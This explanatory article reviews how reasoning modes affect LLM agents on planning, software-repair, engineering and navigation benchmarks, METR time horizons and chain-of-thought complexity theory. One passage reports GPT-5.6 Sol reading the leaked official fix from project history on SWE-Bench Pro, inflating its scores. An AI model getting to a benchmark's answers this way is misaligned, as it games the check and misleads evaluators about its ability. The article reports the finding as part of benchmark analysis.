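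The researchers built each task backwards from a solution. They started with a basic trip or set of products and added the user's requirements, such as a flight after 7:00. Next they added obstacles not stated in the request, such as an attraction closed on the planned day or a flight with too few seats. Finally, they adjusted the database so exactly one optimal solution remained.

In a sample itinerary, three people travel from Hefei to Nanjing for two days, with a birthday dinner on the first evening. On the second day, they reach the Nanjing Museum by taxi at 08:37 and wait for it to open at 09:00. They leave at 12:30 for a restaurant 240 m away, then visit a pedestrian street and reach the station at 16:23 for a train at 17:48. The plan lists a price for every taxi, meal and ticket, for a total of 2,923 yuan.

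Suppose the museum were closed that day. Moving the visit to the first day would force other changes, because lunch has to be near the museum, the taxi fares depend on the order of the stops, and each arrival time depends on the ride before it. The planner would have to recalculate much of both days and then check that the new total still fits the budget.

The sample also shows how easily a plan can omit a journey. The group stays in Laomendong, an old quarter of the city, until 17:00, and dinner at a teahouse begins at 17:00 with no journey in between. Earlier that day, the itinerary includes even a five-minute walk of 40 m. Unless the teahouse is where the group already is, the omission breaks the rule that every change of place needs a journey.

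In shopping tasks, the best choice of one product can depend on the prices of the others. One sample cart contains running shoes at 899 yuan and a sports top at 289, for a total of 1,188. Suppose a coupon takes 200 yuan off any cart of at least 1,200. Choosing a 309-yuan top instead would raise the total to 1,208, and the coupon would then reduce it to 1,008, which is 180 yuan less than the original cart. A model that picks the cheapest suitable product each time would miss this saving. The model may also have to look up the user's clothing size or delivery address, which requests often leave out.

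To score a travel plan, a language model converts the itinerary into a standard format, and code then runs 21 feasibility checks, such as opening hours, overlapping activities and correct sums. These checks form eight groups, and a group earns credit only if all its checks pass. A separate score is 1 if the plan meets every requirement the user stated and 0 otherwise. The plan counts as correct only when both scores are perfect. For shopping, one score is the share of the right products in the cart, and the other requires the entire cart to be right.

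### An uneven gain from thinking

In March 2026, Zhang and colleagues updated several shopping tasks and corrected some answers. The table uses the corrected results. Each cell gives the percentage with thinking off, then with thinking at maximum effort, averaged over four runs.

| Model | Travel: feasibility | Travel: all user requirements met | Travel: whole plan correct | Shopping: right products | Shopping: whole cart correct |
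|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 54.3 → 88.5 | 29.9 → 83.3 | 0.4 → 35.0 | 59.4 → 88.4 | 13.1 → 61.4 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 67.5 → 79.3 | 58.8 → 70.9 | 6.7 → 22.7 | 81.0 → 83.7 | 46.0 → 51.4 |
| Qwen3-Max | 36.7 → 64.0 | 30.7 → 61.7 | 0.8 → 13.8 | 72.3 → 80.6 | 30.1 → 45.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37.4 → 47.4 | 12.1 → 35.0 | 0.0 → 0.7 | 76.0 → 84.0 | 38.0 → 54.0 |

With thinking off, none of these models got more than 7% of the travel plans entirely correct. GPT-5.2 gained most from thinking, going from almost no entirely correct trips to more than a third. DeepSeek-V3.2 improved on both travel scores for parts of the plan, and nearly tripled the share of trips that met all the user's requirements. Yet hardly any of its trips were entirely correct, because the strictest score counts only plans that pass every check. Its gain in entirely correct plans came almost entirely from shopping.

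Claude 4.5 Opus shows the opposite pattern, gaining 16 points on travel and about 5 on shopping. In the original results, it gained nothing on shopping, scoring 45.8% with thinking off and 45.0% with it on. That result now seems to have come from the faulty tasks and answers rather than from a limit on how much deliberation helps.

The size of DeepSeek-V3.2's shopping gain is also uncertain. Correcting the results halved the measured gain, from 32 points to 16. The model's score with thinking off rose from 10.6% to 38.0%, while Claude's barely changed. A few corrected answers would hardly produce such a large change in only one model, so the conditions of DeepSeek's run may have changed too.

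Thinking helps some models more than others partly because they start from different scores. With thinking off, GPT-5.2 got only 13% of carts right, against 46% for Claude 4.5 Opus, so GPT-5.2 had far more room to improve. Claude may also have reasoned in the ordinary text between its tool calls, as Qwen3 models do in their visible answers, but nobody has checked this for DeepPlanning.

Qwen-3.5-Plus, a later model, got slightly more trips and carts right with thinking off (26.3% and 48.9%) than with thinking on (25.0% and 46.7%). The differences are small enough to be chance, but the earlier finding by Zhang and colleagues that thinking always helps no longer holds for every model on their leaderboard.

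With thinking enabled, Claude 4.5 Opus also made fewer tool calls per travel task (72.9 instead of 79.5) and needed fewer rounds of interaction (12.5 instead of 16.9). Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that planning ahead replaces redundant trial and error. That is plausible, since the plans also improved, but the figures exclude the text the model generated while thinking, so we can't tell from them whether thinking reduced total computation.

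Deliberation doesn't always reduce the number of lookups. The best model in the original study, GPT-5.2 at high effort, made about 224 tool calls per travel task. It took nearly ten times as many rounds as its predecessor GPT-5.1, which bundled many calls into each round, and it scored 12.7% higher. Models that made more tool calls generally produced better plans, probably because a model that never looks up a travel time has to guess it.

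### The failures that remain

Zhang and colleagues examined 140 failed runs by Claude 4.5 Opus with thinking on, 80 from travel and 60 from shopping, and sorted the errors by cause. Failures of global optimisation were the most common, with 101 in travel and 52 in shopping. The travel count exceeds the number of runs because one run can contain several errors. Violations of implicit constraints, such as trying to book four seats on a flight with two left, were second in travel with 86, and shopping had 21. Claude also skipped lookups, misused tools and sometimes retrieved the right fact but wrote down a wrong one, such as a price of 150 yuan for something that cost 100.

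The broad category of global optimisation includes failures to find the best combination of products and coupons, a task that requires searching through alternatives. It also includes overlapping activities, which a careful reading of the finished schedule would reveal, and too many restaurants of the same type. These errors need different remedies, and counting them together does little to show whether Claude was bad at searching or checking. The study also predates the corrected shopping answers, so some of the 60 carts counted as failures may have been right.

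There is no matching count for Claude with thinking off, so the errors that remain can't show which ones thinking fixed. Global errors could dominate because thinking does little for them, or because they were even more common without it and thinking removed only some of them. Selecting only failed runs makes the effect of thinking even harder to judge, since requirements that the model usually meets will rarely appear among its failures.

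Shopping errors look less global in *HGM-Dual* (Paul, Quan and colleagues, 2026), which used fixed rules to classify the errors of GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller reasoning model, at high effort. The model's most common shopping error, which occurred in 24.2% of 60 tasks, was choosing a product that lacked a feature the user had asked for, which is a local constraint. In travel, its most common errors concerned feasible timing and the structure of each day. Even with thinking on, smaller models can fail at requirements that involve no trade-off.

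Longer and more constrained tasks remain harder for reasoning models. Zhang and colleagues found that the travel scores of three models, including Claude 4.5 Opus, fell as trips lengthened from two days to seven. Shopping accuracy fell as tasks added price limits and then coupons. A longer trip brings both more chances for ordinary mistakes and more interacting constraints, so either could explain the drop in travel scores.

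### Newer models and better software

Claude 4.6 Opus, at maximum effort, leads Zhang and colleagues' March 2026 leaderboard. It got 61.5% of trips right, against 22.7% for Claude 4.5 Opus with thinking on. Both models were deliberating, so the thinking setting cannot explain this gain, which is larger than any of the four travel gains from switching thinking on. Progress on shopping was slower, and Claude 4.6 Opus got 56.2% of carts right, fewer than GPT-5.2 (61.4%) or Gemini 3 Flash (61.6%), although Gemini got only 5.9% of trips right.

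More recently, Paul and colleagues had GPT-5.4 repeatedly rewrite the harness of GPT-5.4-mini and test the changes, using 4,000 trial plans in each domain. A harness is the software around a model, made up of the instructions, the tools and the procedure the model follows when using them. With no change to its weights, GPT-5.4-mini's share of correct trips rose from 25.0% to 64.4%, and its share of correct carts from 50.8% to 66.7%.

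Half of the 120 test tasks in each domain had also guided the rewriting, which could have inflated these scores. Most of the travel gain appears to be real, though, since the share of trips with any error fell from 73.3% to 34.6% in the unseen half. Most of the timing and structure errors disappeared. GPT-5.4-mini could therefore produce many plans that it had missed with its original instructions, so a low score on DeepPlanning can reflect a poor harness as well as a poor planner.

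HeroBench offers similar evidence from a standard model, GPT-4.1-mini. Anokhin and colleagues placed it in a loop where one agent broke the task into parts and another criticised the result, and success on tasks at the third difficulty level rose from 15% to 60%. The loop did some of what a reasoning model does in its trace, dividing up the work and checking it before acting. A more elaborate system with several specialised agents succeeded on 10%, less than the model alone, so extra text and checking don't always help.

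The benefit also depends on the model. When Paul and colleagues applied their method to Mistral Medium 3.5, its average score for meeting constraints rose from 32 to 42, but its share of fully correct plans stayed at 1.6%. *Adaptive Consistency Graph for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes another method, which organises the evidence that an agent collects. With it, GPT-5.6 Luna completed only 12.4% of DeepPlanning tasks and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 11.7%, though both models solved more than 60% of the tasks in both a web research benchmark and a software repair benchmark.

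## The gap in software, engineering and other technical work

Thinking has a less consistent effect in technical work than in formal planning. Turning it on raised one small model's success rate at software repair from almost zero to about one in six, but made a larger model slightly worse at engineering design. This is partly because a software agent can work through a problem in its tool calls even with thinking off, by running commands and reading the results. Many of the best-known results also compare different models, so they can't show how much thinking contributes.

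### Software repair with thinking on and off

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 bug reports and feature requests from real Python projects. An agent receives one report and a copy of the project, searches the files, edits the code and runs it. The benchmark then runs its own tests on the result. The steps depend on each other, so an agent that traces a bug to the wrong file will waste most of the work that follows.

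*SWE-AGILE* (2026) compares three settings of Qwen3-8B on this benchmark. The model generates reasoning before every action in two of them, but has access to its reasoning from earlier steps in only one.

| Setting | Average steps per attempt | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking off | 43.95 | 0.03% |
| Thinking on, earlier reasoning kept | 26.08 | 12.42% |
| Thinking on, earlier reasoning discarded | 15.77 | 15.83% |

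Solving one of the 500 tasks would give a score of 0.2%, so the 0.03% must be either an average over many runs or the fraction 0.03, meaning 3%. The gap is large either way. With thinking off, the agent took almost three times as many steps as in the best setting and solved almost none of the tasks.

Discarding old reasoning worked better than keeping it, even though the model then had less information. The reasoning seems to have helped mainly with choosing the next action, while the edited files and command outputs preserved the information needed later. An 8-billion-parameter model may also handle long inputs poorly, so larger models might not show the same effect.

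For larger models, the best evidence comes from comparing effort settings. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran eight models at several effort levels on two agent benchmarks, keeping tasks, prompts and agent software fixed. Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 tasks that an agent carries out through a command line, and SWE-Bench Pro consists of software repair tasks. Models often solved more tasks in total at higher effort, but every model failed some Terminal-Bench tasks at its highest setting that it had solved at its lowest. Each model tried each task only once per setting, so chance could explain many of these reversals.

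Leaked answers are a more serious problem for these comparisons. In the original SWE-Bench Pro, the project's saved history can contain the official fix. GPT-5.6 Sol read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high effort. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's success rate at extra-high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. These percentages all match whole numbers out of 44, which suggests a fall from 34 solved tasks to 26. All eight models scored lower on the corrected version at their highest setting. Some of the apparent benefit of deliberation on the original benchmark therefore came from finding the existing fix more often.

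In reverse engineering, where an agent must work out what a compiled program does, *Reveree* (2026) found that the effect of effort depended on the model. Claude Opus scored 0.517 at low effort and 0.448 at extra-high, while OpenAI's Codex rose from 0.241 to 0.345 at its highest setting. The scores match a set of 29 challenges, which would mean that Opus solved two fewer at the higher setting and Codex solved three more. These differences are too small to show that more effort hurts Opus or helps Codex.

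### Tool calls in place of a trace

Suppose a program crashes on some dates in February. A model without tools has to trace the code in text, working out each variable's value for one date after another. An agent can run the program on 28 February and 29 February, see that only the second date crashes, and print the variables just before the crash. The output of each command becomes part of the text the model reads before its next action, just as an intermediate result in a reasoning trace does. Turning off thinking removes the trace but leaves this record of commands and results.

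Sun and colleagues' results for GPT-5.6 Luna show how an agent can make up for a lack of reasoning by taking more actions. On the tasks it solved at every setting, Luna averaged 5.4 model calls at low effort and 21.5 with reasoning off. Running without reasoning cost 4.58 times as much because the model had to reread a growing history at every call. A score that counts only solved tasks would not show this difference.

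Qwen3-8B also took many more steps with thinking off, but the extra steps did not make up for the missing reasoning. Extra actions can replace deliberation only if the model learns something from their results. The Luna figures also exclude every task that Luna failed in at least one of its settings, so they do not measure how often turning reasoning off caused a failure.

More effort can also lead an agent to take more actions. On SWE-Bench Pro tasks that it solved at every effort level, GPT-5.6 Sol made 14.7 calls at low effort and 28.4 at extra-high. On Terminal-Bench tasks that it passed at both its lowest and highest effort levels, Claude Sonnet 5 went from 6.6 verification steps to 12.3. Comparisons between effort levels therefore reflect changes in how the agent works as well as in how long it thinks.

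*SWE-Test* (2026) varies effort and feedback separately. An agent running GLM-5.1 had to predict inputs that expose software vulnerabilities, with or without feedback from the environment. The table gives the number of successes in 60 trials.

| Effort | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 4 | 15 |
| Medium | 2 | 17 |
| High | 11 | 23 |

The agent did better at low effort with feedback than at high effort without it. Raising effort from low to high still helped when the agent had feedback, adding eight successes, compared with seven without feedback.

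The types of failure may explain why both helped. *SWE-Test* divides them into navigation failures and constraint failures. Judging by the names, a navigation failure means the input never reaches the vulnerable code, and a constraint failure means it gets there but doesn't meet the conditions that trigger the flaw. At low effort, feedback halved navigation failures from 26 to 13 and raised success in the remaining trials from 4 of 34 to 15 of 47. With feedback available, high effort left navigation failures almost unchanged at 14 but raised success in the remaining trials to 23 of 46. Feedback may show the agent where its input went, but the agent still has to work out which values will trigger the flaw. This explanation is tentative because there were only 60 trials per setting.

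A program can sometimes do that calculation too. If the conditions are equations, the agent can write them down and run a solver. GPT-5.4 similarly did far better on planning problems once it could pass them to a classical planner. The model still has to state the problem correctly, but it no longer has to search for the answer in text.

### A design with coupled parameters

*Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents 101 engineering design tasks from nine fields, including control systems, mechanical systems and analog circuits. The model has to commit to numbers in its design before anyone simulates them. A program then tests the design, often by simulation, and the design passes only if it meets every requirement.

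One of their examples is a controller for the temperature of a stirred tank. Many different controllers can work, but each has to respond quickly without becoming unstable. Here is a simplified version with made-up numbers. Left alone, the tank moves towards the temperature that its heater can sustain, with a time constant of one minute. The controller has two settings. The integral setting, I, keeps adding heat for as long as the tank is below its target. The proportional setting, P, takes heat away as the tank warms up. If T is the rise in temperature since the start and R is the rise wanted, the tank follows this equation:

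$$T'' + (1+P)\,T' + I\,T = I\,R$$

The speed of the response depends on √I. The overshoot, which is how far the temperature rises past its target, depends on the damping ratio (1 + P) / (2√I). The tank overshoots when this ratio is below 1, and a lower ratio means a larger overshoot. Changing I to fix the speed therefore also changes the overshoot.

Suppose the tank's temperature must complete 90% of its rise within 1.5 minutes and overshoot by at most 5%. The heater's output must also never exceed 1.5 times the level that holds the tank at its target.

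| I | P | Time to 90% | Overshoot | Peak heater output | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.9 min | none | 1.0 | too slow |
| 4 | 1 | 1.1 min | 16% | 1.7 | overshoots and overloads the heater |
| 2 | 1 | 1.9 min | 4% | 1.2 | too slow |
| 4 | 3 | 1.9 min | none | 1.1 | too slow |
| 4 | 2 | 1.4 min | 3% | 1.4 | meets all three limits |

Raising I from 1 to 4 makes the tank fast enough but causes a large overshoot. Lowering I to 2 fixes the overshoot but makes the tank too slow again. With P at 1, no value of I meets both limits, so a designer who changes only I can alternate between these two problems indefinitely. Keeping I at 4 and raising P to about 2 solves both, but raising P to 3 slows the tank too much.

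One would expect a standard model that answers at once to choose a textbook value for each setting, or to fix the last problem it noticed without rechecking the others. A reasoning model can recalculate all three results for each candidate and reject those that fail. The benchmark results only partly fit this expectation. The table gives the percentage of attempts that passed, with three attempts per task.

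| Comparison | All fields | Control | Mechanical | Digital hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off → on | 22.6 → 20.1 | 16.7 → 18.5 | 14.3 → 9.5 | 33.3 → 17.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 17.9 → 25.5 | 27.3 → 36.4 | 0.0 → 4.8 | 25.6 → 38.5 |
| GPT-4o → o3 | 15.7 → 34.4 | 18.5 → 35.2 | 0.0 → 23.8 | 10.3 → 20.5 |

Only the Claude row compares the same model with and without thinking, and it shows no overall benefit from thinking. In control design, Claude passed one more of 54 attempts with thinking. Most of its overall decline came from digital hardware. The other two rows compare different models, so their larger gains cannot be attributed to deliberation alone.

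The answer format probably helped the standard models. Guo and colleagues required every model to write step-by-step reasoning in a separate field before giving its final design, so Claude could work out the numbers even with thinking off, as it could in Goebel and Zips's planning tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also dates from early 2025, and a current hybrid model might gain more from thinking.

No model passed a single attempt at the analog circuit tasks, with or without thinking. A few lines of algebra can predict the result for the tank, but circuit designers usually rely on simulation because their equations are too complicated to solve by hand. An agent with a simulator could try a design, read the result and adjust the design, as a software agent revises code after a test fails.

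### Robot routes and the Delft study

*Navigating Task Complexity* (Dicke, 2026), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, compared two different models on robot navigation, the standard model Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and the reasoning model Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the study, 226 students wrote instructions for a robot on a grid of 13 by 7 cells. The robot had to visit three checkpoints in any order without hitting an obstacle. Both models received the same instructions, and a program checked every move they planned.

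| | Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Plans that succeeded | 22.0% | 51.5% |
| Plans with a collision | 61.0% | 31.7% |
| Refusals to plan | 4.1% | 5.1% |
| Success when the user stated only the goal | 13.6% | 52.0% |
| Success when the user listed waypoints | 38.1% | 46.9% |

In the last two rows, Gemini 2.5 Pro led by 38 percentage points when it had to find the route itself, but by only 9 when the user gave at least three coordinates along the way. Its advantage was therefore mostly in planning the route rather than in turning instructions into moves. This doesn't show that deliberation caused the advantage, because the two models belong to different generations and Flash-Lite is a small, cheap model. Dicke did not test either model with thinking both on and off.

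Dicke also concludes that reasoning models tend to refuse a task rather than produce an unsafe plan. But on the task that both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash-Lite attempted, they refused at nearly the same rate, and almost a third of Pro's plans still hit an obstacle. Pro's refusal rate rose to 15.9% only on the hardest task, which had four checkpoints in a fixed order and no repeated cells. Flash-Lite never attempted that task, so it might have refused more often too.

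On the hardest task, Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate fell to 22.0%. It succeeded in 94.6% of runs whose traces contained no phrases such as "I made a mistake" and in 7.1% of runs with three such phrases. Dicke notes that this doesn't show that backtracking causes failure, since a hard problem can produce both.

### METR's time horizons

The most widely cited measure of progress on long technical tasks comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR researchers including Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model has an even chance of completing. They measure length by the time a skilled person takes to do the task, not the time the model takes. The time horizon also differs from horizon length, which counts the model's own steps.

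METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR first pays professionals to do the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times, or uses an estimate where it lacks reliable timings. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then gives the model tools and runs it six times on each task. Finally, it fits a curve to the results, of roughly this form:

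$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^b}$$

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and b is 1, the model has an 80% chance of completing a 30-minute task and a 20% chance of completing an eight-hour one.

METR excludes tasks that are long only because they repeat something. It counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that can be understood only from the earlier attempts. The time horizon is therefore a better measure of how well a model handles work whose steps depend on each other than of how long a repetitive plan it can carry out.

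An average near 50% can hide large differences between tasks. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If random slips at a constant rate caused its failures, most tasks of that length would have had mixed results. The split suggests that many tasks contained something GPT-5 could not do.

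Horizons have grown quickly. In March 2025, Ziegler and colleagues estimated the horizon of the best models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at about 50 minutes and found that it had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Less than a year later, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because few tasks were long enough to challenge the model. METR now labels measurements above 16 hours on those tasks as unreliable.

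*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's latest update, published in November. It adds much longer tasks and finds that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish work that takes a person about a week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). The horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. Most of the human times for the new tasks are estimated, not measured.

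The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single model's horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis and included uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. Doubling times changed by less than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times could move individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Equal multiples of the horizon don't represent equal progress, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. At one doubling every seven months, a 50-minute horizon in early 2025 implies about 25 minutes in the summer of 2024, shortly before o1 appeared. Some of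 the rapid growth around that time may have come from models crossing the 2-to-30-minute range, where small improvements produce large jumps in the horizon.

METR's tasks also have clear goals that a program can check, which suits agents that test their own work. The November update includes a few tasks that require judgment, according to Faisal. In one, models had to design AI evaluations for METR's own research, and METR's staff found none of the results good enough to use.

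Time horizons compare successive models, which METR may also run in different software, so they can't separate the effect of deliberation from other progress. METR has measured both DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, but its log lists no hybrid model tested with thinking both on and off. Testing one both ways on the same tasks would give a direct estimate of the effect, though the estimate would be too low if the agent made more tool calls to compensate for the missing reasoning trace when thinking was off.

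## What written steps let a transformer compute

Complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems need, partly explains why deliberation helps. Nearly all the models compared so far are transformers, neural networks that perform only a fixed number of sequential operations before producing each token. A model that writes down an intermediate result and reads it back can continue the computation from there.

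### Why a single pass has a fixed depth

A transformer is a stack of layers, often several dozen. In each layer, attention lets every position in the text collect information from earlier positions, and a small network then transforms the result at each position separately. A layer handles all positions at the same time, but it can't start until the layer below has finished. A longer prompt therefore adds parallel work but no layers, so a 60-layer model applies 60 layers in sequence whether the prompt has 100 tokens or 100,000.

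Each token the model writes becomes input to the first layer on the next pass. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu et al., 2024) describes this as resetting the depth to zero, because the first layer can now use a result that took every layer to compute. Over 1,000 tokens, a 60-layer model can apply up to 60,000 layers in sequence.

Attention also lets a later pass read the internal vectors of earlier passes, but this adds no depth, because layer 30 can use only what earlier positions had computed by layer 29. A result from the last layer can return to the first layer only as a written token. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits, so a complicated intermediate result takes many tokens to write down.

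### Following a ball under five cups

Suppose a ball starts under cup 2 in a row of five, and someone swaps two cups at a time. The cups are numbered by their place in the row. A model that writes the ball's position after every swap produces the right-hand column of this table:

| Swap | Ball afterwards |
|---|---|
| 1: places 2 and 4 | 4 |
| 2: places 1 and 4 | 1 |
| 3: places 3 and 5 | 1 |
| 4: places 1 and 3 | 3 |
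| 5: places 2 and 5 | 3 |
| 6: places 3 and 4 | 4 |
| 7: places 4 and 5 | 5 |
| 8: places 1 and 5 | 1 |

Computing each line requires only the previous position and the current swap. The calculation is no harder for the thousandth swap than for the first, so a few layers are enough for each one.

A model that writes nothing has to get from the eight swaps to the answer in one pass. It can't apply swap 8 to the ball yet, because it doesn't know where the ball will be by then. It can, however, work out what swaps 7 and 8 together would do to a ball in any of the five places. It can do the same for the other three pairs at the same time, and then combine the results:

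| Swaps combined | From 1 | From 2 | From 3 | From 4 | From 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 3–4 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 5–6 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 7–8 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 1–4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 5–8 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 1–8 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

The last row sends a ball from place 2 to place 1, which matches the first table. This method takes three rounds for eight swaps, and doubling the number of swaps adds one round. A thousand swaps need 10 rounds and a million need 20. The number of rounds grows slowly, but it eventually exceeds what a model with a fixed number of layers can perform.

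### Which problems need depth

Researchers prove limits of this kind by comparing transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest chain of gates from input to output, and its size is the number of gates. The table lists the main classes of problem for an input of length n. All the circuits grow in size no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³.

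| Class | What solves its problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AC⁰ | circuits of fixed depth, with AND, OR and NOT gates | checking whether a list contains a given word |
| TC⁰ | the same, plus majority gates, which output 1 when most of their inputs are 1 | adding up a list of numbers |
| NC¹ | circuits whose depth grows with log n, with at most two inputs per gate | tracking five cups |
| L | programs whose memory grows with log n | checking whether two places in a network of two-way roads are connected |
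| P | programs whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of n | working out the output of a given circuit |

Each class contains the ones above it. Mathematicians have proved that TC⁰ is larger than AC⁰, and most believe, but have not proved, that NC¹ is larger than TC⁰. Barrington showed in 1986 that tracking five cups is as hard as any problem in NC¹. If fixed-depth circuits with majority gates could track five cups through any number of swaps, TC⁰ and NC¹ would therefore be equal. Such circuits do exist for three or four cups.

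The addition example shows that a task people do one step at a time may not need to be sequential. Each running total depends on the one before, but the order of the numbers doesn't matter, unlike the order of the swaps, so a circuit can count all the numbers' contributions at once.

### The main theorems

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how a transformer's computational power grows with the number of tokens it writes before answering. They consider a transformer of fixed depth whose internal numbers have about log n bits for an input of n tokens, enough to store a position in the text.

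| Written steps | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| none | only problems in TC⁰ |
| about log n | only problems in L |
| about n | anything that a machine with a fixed number of states can track, including the cups, but nothing that takes much longer than n² time |
| any fixed power of n | exactly the problems in P |

The first row implies that a transformer can't track five cups without written steps if NC¹ is larger than TC⁰. The third row shows that one written step per swap is enough.

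A logarithmic number of steps adds little because a circuit can try every possible trace in parallel and keep the one in which every token is what the model would have written. Ten tokens with two options each, for example, allow only 1,024 traces. Li and colleagues used this argument to show that such short traces leave the transformer within TC⁰, under slightly different assumptions about arithmetic.

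The limits in the table hold for ordinary transformers, but the proofs that written steps add power use an idealised transformer. Its attention averages over the best-matching positions and ignores the rest, and its normalisation, which rescales the vectors between layers, is more flexible than usual. Later work has dropped the idealised attention. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* by Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), transformers with standard attention can imitate any computer program if the number of steps is unlimited.

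Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, proved similar results for two kinds of school mathematics, evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving systems of linear equations. Both use whole numbers that wrap around at a prime, as hours do on a clock. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no fixed-depth transformer can solve these problems at every length without written steps, unless its width grows faster than any power of the length. With written steps, a transformer of fixed size can solve them at every length, using five layers for the arithmetic and four for the equations.

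They also proved that written steps let a transformer carry out a broad class of dynamic programming, which solves a problem by storing and reusing the answers to smaller ones. For example, a route planner can find the shortest route to each town from the shortest routes to the towns before it.

Li and colleagues proved the most general version, for a transformer that stores each number in a fixed number of bits, as real hardware does. Without written steps, it can solve only problems in AC⁰, so it can't tell whether a long enough list contains an odd number of ones. With T written steps, it can simulate any circuit of T gates. Each token it writes is the output of one gate. Attention retrieves the two earlier values that the gate needs, and the small network in the layer combines them.

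The construction stores the circuit's wiring in the position encoding, the numbers that mark each token's place in the input. It also allows a different transformer for every input length. No company builds a model this way, so the theorem describes what the architecture permits rather than how deployed models work.

### Results from 2026

Most of these separations rest on unproved beliefs such as NC¹ being larger than TC⁰. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved one that does not. For any reasonable step budget r(n) of at least n, transformers with slightly more steps can solve strictly more problems:

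$$\mathrm{CoT}(r(n)) \subsetneq \mathrm{CoT}(r(n)^{1+\varepsilon}) \quad \text{for every } \varepsilon > 0$$

CoT(r(n)) is the set of yes-or-no problems that a transformer can solve with a number of written steps proportional to r(n). With n^1.01 steps, for example, a transformer can solve some problems that it cannot solve with n steps.

The proof starts from the time hierarchy theorem, a 1960s result that computers can solve more problems given more time. Because transformers and ordinary computers can simulate each other with moderate overhead, the theorem implies that transformers can solve more problems with r⁹ steps than with r. To prove the same for a smaller increase, from r to r^(1+ε), Le and colleagues pad the input with meaningless symbols, so the same number of steps is smaller relative to the input's length. If this increase didn't help, the padding argument would imply that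 the next one didn't either, and so on up to r⁹, which contradicts the first result. The proof doesn't identify an everyday task that needs the extra steps.

In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which many results about hard problems had assumed. None of the theorems above depends on it. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the textbook case of a problem with interlocking constraints, in which n variables must each be set to true or false to meet a list of conditions on up to three variables each. It held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) time, for some constant c above zero, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains.

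The hypothesis implied a minimum length for reasoning traces. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that an ordinary computer can simulate t written steps in roughly t² time, so a problem that takes time T needs a trace of at least about √T steps. For the hardest cases of 3-SAT, the minimum would have been at least about 2^(cn/2) steps. The refutation removes this bound, but a slightly weaker one may replace it. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) recommend an older conjecture, the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which the new algorithms do not refute. They show that it rules out solving 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) time for any ε above zero. If the conjecture holds, traces for the hardest cases must still exceed 2^(n^0.99) steps.

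The faster algorithm also changes nothing in practice. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (2026) compares the running time guaranteed by OpenAI's proof with 2^n, the time needed to try every combination. For inputs with a bounded number of conditions per variable, the guaranteed time is shorter only when the number of variables and conditions exceeds 2 to the power of a billion.

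By these bounds, tracking the state while following a plan takes a trace proportional to the plan's length, as with the cups. Finding a plan whose choices satisfy interlocking constraints can take an astronomically long trace in the worst case, although many practical problems are much easier. The lengths of the successful Blocksworld traces that Bohnet and colleagues measured are more consistent with tracking state than with extensive search.

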